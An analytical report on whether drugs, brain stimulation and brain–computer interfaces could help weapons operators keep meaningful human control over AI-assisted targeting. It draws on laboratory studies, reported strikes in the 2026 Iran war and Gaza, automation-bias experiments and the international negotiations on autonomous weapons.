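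In *Waiting Impulsivity*, 28 healthy volunteers took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate or a placebo and responded to targets on a screen. On the drug, they responded faster to targets, but when a cue signalled a reward, they also responded more often before a target appeared. A weapon operator who expects an attack and badly wants to stop it might also respond too early.

Another concern with modafinil is whether people on it can tell how well they are doing. The Belgian student pilots predicted their performance before each test and rated it afterwards. On the placebo, their predictions correlated weakly with their reaction times (−0.35, negative because better performance means shorter times), and their later ratings correlated moderately (−0.47). On modafinil, neither correlation was significant. Part of the explanation may be harmless, since the drug kept reaction times fairly steady through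 the night and so left less variation to notice. But Van Cutsem and colleagues also cite earlier research in which modafinil made people overconfident, particularly in the first few hours, with some sign of the same effect in rested people.

In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, sixteen people drove a simulator after a night without sleep. Modafinil helped them stay in lane but had less effect on speed control, reactions to a second task and how often they left the road. It also made them rate their driving more highly, perhaps too highly on short trips. People who know they are tired can slow down or ask for relief, but they lose that warning if a drug removes the feeling of tiredness and leaves some of the impairment.

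In *Pharmacological Elevation of Catecholamine Levels Improves Perceptual Decisions, But Not Metacognitive Insight*, healthy adults took atomoxetine, which raises levels of some of the same brain chemicals as the stimulants do, then judged images and rated their confidence. They told the images apart more accurately on the drug, but their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. This matters for operators because they use their confidence to decide which targets to check again.

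The evidence supports using drugs to keep a tired person alert through a night that someone else cannot cover. Caffeine does much of this, and modafinil does it for longer. The evidence gives a force no good reason to medicate rested operators to improve their judgement, and some reason not to. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite a recent military review that makes the same distinction. It accepts modafinil for occasional sleep loss but would ban its use as a "smart drug" because too little is known about the risks.

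### Sending a command from the brain

To send a command through a brain–computer interface, the user imagines a movement or tries to speak. Electrodes record the activity of brain cells, and software trained on the user's patterns works out the intended letter, word or cursor movement.

Implants have become fast. In 2024 the company Neuralink reported that its first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. In 2025 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who used an implant at home to speak at about 56 words a minute. That is a little under 5 bits a second at about one bit per character, the same measure that gives a fast typist 10.

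Sensors outside the head do worse, except in special conditions. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed, and tried to reconstruct the sentences. With scalp electrodes, the software got 67 percent of the characters wrong on average. With a magnetic scanner, which is far too large to wear, it got 32 percent wrong. The keyboard the volunteers were using recorded their sentences much more accurately. In 2015 a team led by Xiaogang Chen reached 5.3 bits a second with scalp electrodes by making each letter on a screen flicker at its own rate and detecting that rate in the user's visual cortex. But this method detects where the user is looking, which an eye-tracking camera can also do.

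A hand on a control still matches or beats the best brain–computer interfaces. Even a much faster interface would do little to speed up a targeting decision, because "approve" or "reject" is at most a one-bit command. If an officer needs 20 seconds to judge a contact and 0.2 seconds to press a button, removing the button press would save about 1 percent of the total time. Cutting the judgement time by 5 percent would save five times as much.

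This use therefore speeds up action, not perception or decision. It would most help an operator who has many commands to give and no free hand, such as a pilot directing drones in combat, although speech might work just as well. Healthy personnel are a long way from using the faster, implanted versions. Lubell and Al-Khateeb note that most implants require high-risk brain surgery, and the people who have accepted that risk were mostly seriously ill or paralysed and had far more to gain than a fighter pilot would.

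### Spotting a target before the person reports it

An interface can also use a brain signal that the operator produces involuntarily. When people watching a rapid stream of pictures see one that contains something they are looking for, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way about 0.3 seconds later. Scalp electrodes can detect this response before the person could press a button, and the person doesn't have to stop at each picture.

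In 2006 Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed five people images at a rate of about ten a second. Software then sorted the images by how strongly the viewer's brain had responded. In a sequence of 2,500 images, this moved 92 percent of the targets into the first 250.

The gain in speed depends on how the analyst reviews the images afterward. Showing 2,500 images at ten a second takes a little over four minutes. If the analyst then examines the first 250 for five seconds each, the total is about 25 minutes. Examining all 2,500 at that pace would take nearly three and a half hours. The analyst works about eight times faster but never looks closely at 8 percent of the targets. False alarms are also common at the first stage. If the sequence contained 50 targets, the first 250 images would include 46 of them and 204 images without targets.

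In a second test, which DARPA reported in 2012, a warning system used a wide-angle camera and software to search a landscape for threats and showed candidates to a person wearing electrodes. Using the person's brain responses as a filter cut the software's false alarms from 810 an hour to five. The combined system recognised 91 percent of the 2,304 targets that appeared each hour and missed about 200.

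Cutting false alarms from 810 to five is a large improvement, but only relative to the image-recognition software of 2012. Software has improved enormously since then, while the brain response has not changed. The 2012 result therefore doesn't show whether adding a viewer with electrodes would still beat good software alone, and a force that wanted to sort images this way today would have to demonstrate that it does.

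This use speeds up perception by finding the pictures worth looking at, but someone must still judge each one. The response shows only that something caught the viewer's attention, which might be a missile launcher or an odd-looking lorry. Whether an attack based on such a signal would count as a human decision is a separate legal question. The method needs only a cap, so image analysts at desks could use it long before soldiers in the field. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that electrical activity from muscles interferes with scalp recordings, and crew members under fire are usually moving.

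### Letting the machine notice overload

In the third use, the system adds or removes work when the operator's readings change, without any action by the operator. This goes further than the workload monitoring that the British and German planners proposed. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a simpler version for pilots, in which a device detects the brain activity that precedes a lapse of attention and sounds an alert.

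In 2014, Daniel Afergan and colleagues at Tufts University used brain readings to adjust the workload of people planning routes for several simulated drones. Sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. When the readings suggested that someone had been overloaded for a while, the system took a drone away, and when they suggested boredom, it added one. Participants made 35 percent fewer errors than in a baseline condition without this adjustment.

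Such a result could arise simply because people do better with help. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell controlled for this in a 2007 experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Operators managed simulated drones while software estimated their workload from bodily signals, including brain activity. Help improved performance more when it came as the software detected high workload than when the same help came at random times. It worked best when the researchers set the workload threshold separately for each operator. The effect of timing is good evidence that the sensors were picking up something useful.

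In Afergan's simulation, no one had to control a drone after the system removed it. In a real operation, a colleague or the software has to take it over. If the software does, the operator's workload falls only because the software gets more freedom at the busiest moment, when mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. It would be safer to let the software take over navigation and routine tasks, but leave each decision to attack to a person or postpone it.

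Unnecessary handovers are another risk, because overload is rare. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5 percent of a ten-hour shift, or 30 minutes, and a sensor checks once a minute. If it detects 80 percent of the overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will raise 24 correct alarms and 57 false ones. Seven in ten alarms would take work away from an operator who was coping, and who would have to catch up when the work was handed back. A force could reduce unnecessary handovers by waiting for several alarms in a row, but it would then react later to real overload.

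Workload sensing protects the time an operator has for a decision by removing other work. This may be more valuable than making the operator perceive, decide or act faster, which it does not do. It is also the closest of these uses to service with healthy personnel, because the sensors are external and a wrong reading need not do much harm if the system only offers help. Its backers still have to show that it detects overload better than simpler signs, such as a growing queue of unanswered messages.

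### Writing information into the brain

The boldest proposals are two-way interfaces that would send an AI's findings directly into the operator's brain. Unlike devices that only read brain activity, these could speed up perception and perhaps the decision itself, if they worked.

So far, researchers can produce only simple sensations by stimulating the brain. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh described a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm with one set of implanted electrodes and felt its touch through another. The sense of touch cut the typical time for a grasping task from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The gain in speed came from restoring a sense that he could not otherwise use with the arm. Other teams have stimulated the visual cortex of blind volunteers, who saw spots of light and could recognise some simple shapes.

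A healthy operator's eyes take in a map or a photograph far faster than an implant can draw it in spots of light. To be worth surgery, an implant would have to convey something like "this contact is probably an airliner, but the identification is four minutes old" more quickly than a screen does. Nobody knows how to write such a thought into a brain, and the operator would still have to weigh it.

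*Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), includes brain–computer interfaces among technologies that are quickly becoming "field-ready tools". That description fits a headband that monitors workload, but not a device that puts a judgement about a target into an operator's mind. British and German planners forecast that two-way interfaces would not arrive before 2050. They may arrive sooner, since the technology for reading brain signals has improved quickly, but demonstrations of writing signals to the brain give little reason to plan a weapon system around two-way interfaces.

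## What human approval adds to AI-assisted targeting

Drugs, brain stimulation and brain interfaces can at best make an operator quicker, more attentive or less overloaded. That improves control over weapons only if control fails because operators are slow or inattentive. Most of the known failures in AI-assisted targeting, including those from a large war in 2026, seem to have had other causes.

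### The pace of the Iran war

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes, which used to take hours or days. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

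US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that they struck more than 13,000 over the six-week war. It is unclear how many of these targets the software found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps Maven identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that analysts had built over years.

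### The school in Minab

On the first morning, at least one US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

The basic cause is fairly well established. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, officials told The New York Times. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two by 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field, play areas and brightly painted walls. The officials spoke anonymously, but the images and verified video fit their account.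 The US government had not formally accepted blame by June or released the inquiry's findings by September.

It is less certain why nobody caught the error. Bloomberg reported in September that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times but nobody updated the targeting database.

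CNN's sources make a more serious allegation in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They say senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. If this is right, the commanders had the warnings and went ahead anyway, so slowness or inattention doesn't explain their decision.

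The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for this kind of mistake. The teams helped draw up lists of schools and religious sites that forces must not strike. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the teams by 90 percent. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site.

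Accounts conflict on AI's part in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, chosen long before the war from intelligence and satellite photographs. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) likewise says the school was on preselected target lists. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images would have revealed the school.

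Bloomberg's sources give AI a larger role. They say Maven let staff vet targets in minutes instead of hours, and that some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later updated Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that people had missed.

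These accounts are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and the software may have helped them act on it faster and with less checking. Lawfare describes this general danger as AI magnifying old sources of error. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the evidence, because investigators reportedly identified overreliance on AI as only one of several causes.

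Time pressure mattered on a scale of hours and days. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if something looks odd. At ten minutes per target, about twenty people working in shifts could have re-examined the first day's entire list. A stimulant might have helped some of them stay awake overnight, but it would not have helped them find an observation stored in a separate database.

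### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, in which an analyst who had used AI mistook the ship's cargo for components related to nuclear weapons. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts it. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error, and one source thought the incident had "almost started a war".

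Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) describes the tool as a chatbot that the analyst used to assess intelligence on the cargo. The public reports do not explain how the chatbot contributed to the mistake. It may have invented a fact, or the analyst may have misread an accurate answer. The reports also do not explain how the error was discovered, which is unfortunate because some human check evidently worked.

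A boarding operation takes planning, so there was probably time for several people to question the report. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out where their information came from and how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source. Even alert officers who receive the report then approve its conclusion because they cannot see its weak point.

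Two days before CNN's story, five witnesses gave Congress the warning about human approval that Oliverio reported. They spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their warning is informed opinion, partly from organisations that campaign on the issue, and is not new evidence about how often approval fails.

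### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women.

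According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking several hundred of its identifications by hand and finding about 90 percent correct. If so, the army knew that roughly one in ten was wrong. Confirming that a target is male removes only the errors that involve women. If women made up a fifth of the errors, eight wrongly identified men would remain in every hundred proposals.

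The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Both sides could be partly right, because an army can require independent checks while officers under pressure skip them. Records of what reviewers opened, and for how long, would do much to show whether officers made the checks, but the military has not published them.

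If the officers are right, their superiors considered such a brief check sufficient. An enhanced officer might have confirmed the target's sex in fifteen seconds instead of twenty. This would have improved the check only if the officer had used the time saved to examine other evidence, and the army had rewarded doing so.

### How readily people follow a machine

Laboratory experiments can isolate undue trust in automation from the confusion of war. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events 3 percent of the time. Both groups could see reliable gauges. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence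 may have made the same kind of mistake.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident people were in themselves, and whether the aid was described as well tested.

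The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to trained officers. It still suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators with just enough knowledge to be at the stage where people are most likely to trust AI too much.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right or wrong, and they usually followed its advice even when it was wrong. Compared with people who had no AI, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. They also became more confident, even when it had misled them. The researchers tested whether time pressure explained why participants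 followed wrong advice.

If the assistant is right in a share *p* of cases, those figures imply an average change of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 0.375. Relying on even a mediocre assistant therefore improved results on average, so it would be hard to persuade people to stop. All of the harm comes from the cases where the assistant is wrong, which human approval is supposed to catch.

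People did worse under time pressure, but they followed wrong advice even without it. In the third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but they still followed wrong advice. This weakens the case for augmentation, because an operator who gains a few seconds may still accept a wrong recommendation.

Expertise and training do not seem to be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Half saw sound advice from a chatbot and scored 84.9 percent. The other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3 percent. The trial was small, but the doctors were working in their own field and had more than ten minutes for each case.

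### Whether people improve on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to assess how well people and AI perform together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall was somewhat larger, 0.27, for tasks that involved making a decision. Adding AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. People apparently knew when to overrule a weaker AI but often overruled a stronger one wrongly. Whether the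 AI explained itself or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

Whether human review raises accuracy may therefore depend on whether the reviewer or the software is better at the task. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. On those figures, analysts should have been able to improve accuracy considerably. Recognition software has improved since, and in the US Air Force's 2025 planning contest the best tool produced a far higher share of viable options than people did. The meta-analysis suggests that human changes to such plans could make them worse.

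The most effective drugs improve rested people's thinking by about 0.2 standard deviations. The measures are not directly comparable, but an improvement of that size would seldom make a person who is much worse than the machine better than it. It would matter more where the two were close in performance.

These averages also leave out much of what approval is for. Few of the experiments involved rare errors with terrible consequences, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stopped one strike on a school. An approving officer also has to answer questions that a machine's accuracy at identifying targets does not settle. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers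 whether they should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a community against the force.

There is much less evidence from real operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early US military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the campaign may have changed in other ways at the same time.

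### Why Petrov doubted his screen

Keating notes that people who want a human in the loop often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983, Petrov overrode a warning from a satellite system that had reported one American missile launch and then four more. Investigators later traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In interviews Petrov gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system was new, and Petrov, an engineer who knew it well, did not fully trust it. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. He was never completely sure he was right.

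Simple probability strongly supports Petrov's judgment. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night was one in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would mean a real one only about 1 percent of the time. If only one attack in a hundred would start with so few missiles, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. To reach this conclusion, Petrov needed to know how wars start and how often the system was wrong.

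Someone reviewing targets faces the opposite odds. If nine in ten proposals are correct, the reviewer's doubts will often be mistaken. Suppose something looks odd in half of the wrong proposals and in a tenth of the correct ones. An odd-looking proposal is then wrong only 36 percent of the time. That is easily enough to justify another look, given the harm a mistaken strike can do, but a reviewer who objects will usually be delaying a valid strike. If commanders count delays, reviewers could soon learn not to object.

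Independent evidence helped officers identify another false alarm in November 1979. Exercise data had entered the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

Sources can also agree and be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a US Ranger platoon that had been fighting in the Afghan mountains for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Fatigue may have contributed, but every source supported the same wrong conclusion. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have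 changed the outcome, though he still wants people to decide when to kill.

### Which failures an enhanced operator could prevent

Five causes recur in these cases and experiments, and augmentation bears on them very unequally.

| Cause of failure | Where it appears | What an enhanced operator could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Gaza reviews, hurried vetting before Minab | Check somewhat faster | Commanders still set the pace |
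| Lapsed attention | Not clearly in these wartime cases | Stay alert through a long shift | Little, if the evidence is on the screen |
| Bad or stale data | Minab, Ramos's platoon | Notice an oddity that the screen shows | Facts missing from the screen |
| Undue trust | Probably the Chinese ship, Lavender's users, the experiments | Perhaps check more, though no trial has shown it | The machine is usually right, so trusting it is easy |
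| Pressure to approve | Gaza, Minab if CNN's sources are right | Almost nothing | Orders, quotas and the cost of objecting |

Augmentation can help most with lapsed attention, but that is also the cause of failure with the least support in these wartime cases. This may partly reflect which failures become public. Journalists can more easily find an outdated database entry or a source who resents an order than show that an analyst's mind wandered. These cases also mostly involve strikes chosen in advance, where staying awake matters far less than it does when watching for incoming missiles.

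The causes also reinforce one another. Pressure to approve shortens each check, and a hurried or tired reviewer has more reason to trust the machine. An alert reviewer might resist this pressure for longer, so augmentation could help somewhat even where fatigue is not the main problem. But stimulants may make people more confident without making them more accurate, which would add to undue trust.

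Whether human review stops a wrongful strike depends on more than the reviewer's brain. The evidence against the strike must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and their objection must prevail. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is available in 30 percent of cases, the reviewer notices it half the time, and half of all objections succeed. The review then stops 7.5 percent of wrongful strikes. An augmentation that helped the reviewer notice the evidence 70 percent of the time would raise this to 10.5 percent. Connecting the databases so that the evidence was available in 80 percent of cases would instead raise it to 20 percent, with no change to the reviewer.

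More attentive reviewers would have made little difference at Minab, according to either of two press accounts. An analyst had reportedly noticed the school seven years before the strike. Bloomberg reported that this observation never reached the people choosing targets, while CNN reported that commanders received a warning about old data and overrode it.

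## Whether drugged or stimulated operators exercise meaningful human control

An operator who has been awake for twenty hours takes modafinil to cover a sick colleague's shift. At 4 a.m. the targeting software proposes a strike, and the operator approves it. A person made the decision, as critics of autonomous weapons demand, but the drug kept that person awake and may have changed how they weighed the risk. Whether the operator exercised meaningful human control depends on what that standard requires.

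### Three accounts of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. From 2013 the group argued that the law should require such control over individual attacks. The phrase's vagueness helped it spread, because governments that disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is could still agree that people should control such weapons.

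Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) points out that a British promise not to build autonomous weapons ruled out nothing engineers could make, because the UK then defined such weapons as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which no machine could do. Article 36 wanted the government to specify what human control it would keep over the choice of targets.

Richard Moyes, one of the group's directors, explained the idea in more detail in 2016. He called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the intended result. He also required that people be able to judge and intervene in time, and that someone be accountable.

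Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more general account in 2018, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers after they surrender fails this condition, because the reason to attack has gone. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A clerk who approves strikes without understanding the software does not satisfy the tracing condition, while a commander who understands a weapon well and sets tight limits on it may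 satisfy both conditions without approving each shot.

The two philosophers adapted this from a theory of personal responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to a good reason to do otherwise. Because the theory was originally about minds, it can also be applied to an operator whose mind a drug has altered.

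Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, argue that the human operator must catch the machine's mistakes before they harm civilians, be someone a court could fairly convict if the attack is a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. They doubt that one level of control suits every weapon. By default, they would have a person choose the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles might need no more than a supervisor with a veto. A weapon that loiters, learns or moves in swarms would need closer control because it is harder to predict.

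They would not accept a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch, unless the area and time are so restricted that a person has in effect chosen the targets. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile, for example, searched an area for targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

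### Where states stood at the end of 2026

States negotiate on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the adoption a significant diplomatic breakthrough but says the definition of these systems leaves key questions open. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

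Delegations argued over human control until the last day. A December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use. A similar requirement was back by July, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft lacked.

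On the day of adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair later presented the agreed text as requiring "control and human judgment". With that word order, a state could argue that software limits count as the control and that a human made the judgement earlier. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey had already said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted the importance of human control but said each state should decide its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

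The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia held that existing law was enough, and their opposition blocked the mandate because the conference decides by consensus. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

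National policies therefore still matter most. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires operators to act with appropriate care, though the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it in 2026. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that setting a system's limits in advance could be enough. The British delegation welcomed the experts' report in September 2026 but did not offer a more detailed standard.

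### What the definitions leave out

These accounts and policies cover the weapon and its surroundings in detail, but they mostly assume that the operator is mentally fit. The December draft comes closest to addressing the operator's mental state when it calls for training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise ask designers to make the machine's reasoning clear and armed forces to teach its limits. An exhausted operator could still be unable to use excellent training or a clear interface.

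The omission is understandable, since diplomats wanted to regulate machines, and armed forces already have medical rules on who is fit for duty. But a doctor may clear someone to stay awake at a console without considering whether they can judge a strike, and the officials who approve the weapon may assume its operator will be competent.

Rules on testing could close some of this gap. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". If a force expects its crews to take stimulants, a realistic test would include operators who have taken them. Otherwise the tests would measure only how well operators control the weapon when they are rested.

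### A five-part test

Together, the accounts suggest five questions to ask about any operator: whether they have enough information, enough time, the capacity to judge, and the power to stop the weapon, and whether they are answerable for its use. The first two come mostly from Moyes. The third comes from applying the idea of responding to reasons to the person as well as the machine. The fourth follows from the need for someone to catch mistakes, and all three accounts require the fifth.

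| Condition | Question | What a drug or current could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the operator have accurate, current facts about the target and the machine? | Nothing, though an alert person may notice more of what is on the screen |
| Time | Can they weigh those facts before it is too late? | A little, if they think faster without thinking worse |
| Capacity to judge | Would a good reason not to attack change their decision? | A great deal, for better or worse |
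| Power to stop | Does a refusal actually prevent the attack? | Nothing |
| Answerability | Is there someone who understood enough to be fairly held to account? | It may blur who that is |

An operator has to pass all five. Augmentation cannot supply missing intelligence or make a commander heed an objection, so the dispute over drugs and stimulation is mainly about capacity and answerability.

A force could measure an operator's capacity by mixing deliberately faulty strike proposals into training exercises. The score would be the share of sound proposals the operator approves minus the share of faulty ones. Someone who approves everything scores zero, however quick and alert they are, because the evidence doesn't affect their decisions. Suppose a rested operator approves 95 percent of sound proposals and 20 percent of faulty ones, for a score of 0.75. After a night without sleep, the same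 person approves 90 and 50 percent and scores 0.40. If a stimulant changes those rates to 94 and 30 percent, the score recovers to 0.64. But if it makes the operator readier to approve everything, at 98 and 58 percent, the score stays at 0.40 and more faulty strikes go ahead.

These figures are invented, because no published trial of a drug or electrical stimulation has measured anything like *S* on targeting decisions.

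### An operator on a prescribed stimulant

The argument for counting drugged operators as in control is that a drug can improve their attention while leaving the decision to them. If no one can relieve a tired operator, refusing the drug leaves someone at the console who may fail to notice an ambulance beside the target. A drug that restores the ability to notice it brings the operator closer to meaningful control, much as spectacles help someone who can't read the screen.

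Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this view up to a point. Under the theory, control depends on whether the operator's thinking still responds to reasons, not on whether a chemical helped to bring that about. Caffeine also alters the brain, so an armed force that treated every alteration as a loss of control would have to bar its operators from drinking coffee.

Unlike spectacles, a stimulant might change how much risk a person is willing to take. Some experiments suggest that these drugs can make people gamble more, respond too early or judge their own performance less accurately. The drug could therefore restore an operator's wakefulness while removing the doubt that would have prompted another look. The operator might not notice the change, because the drug has affected the judgement they would use to detect it.

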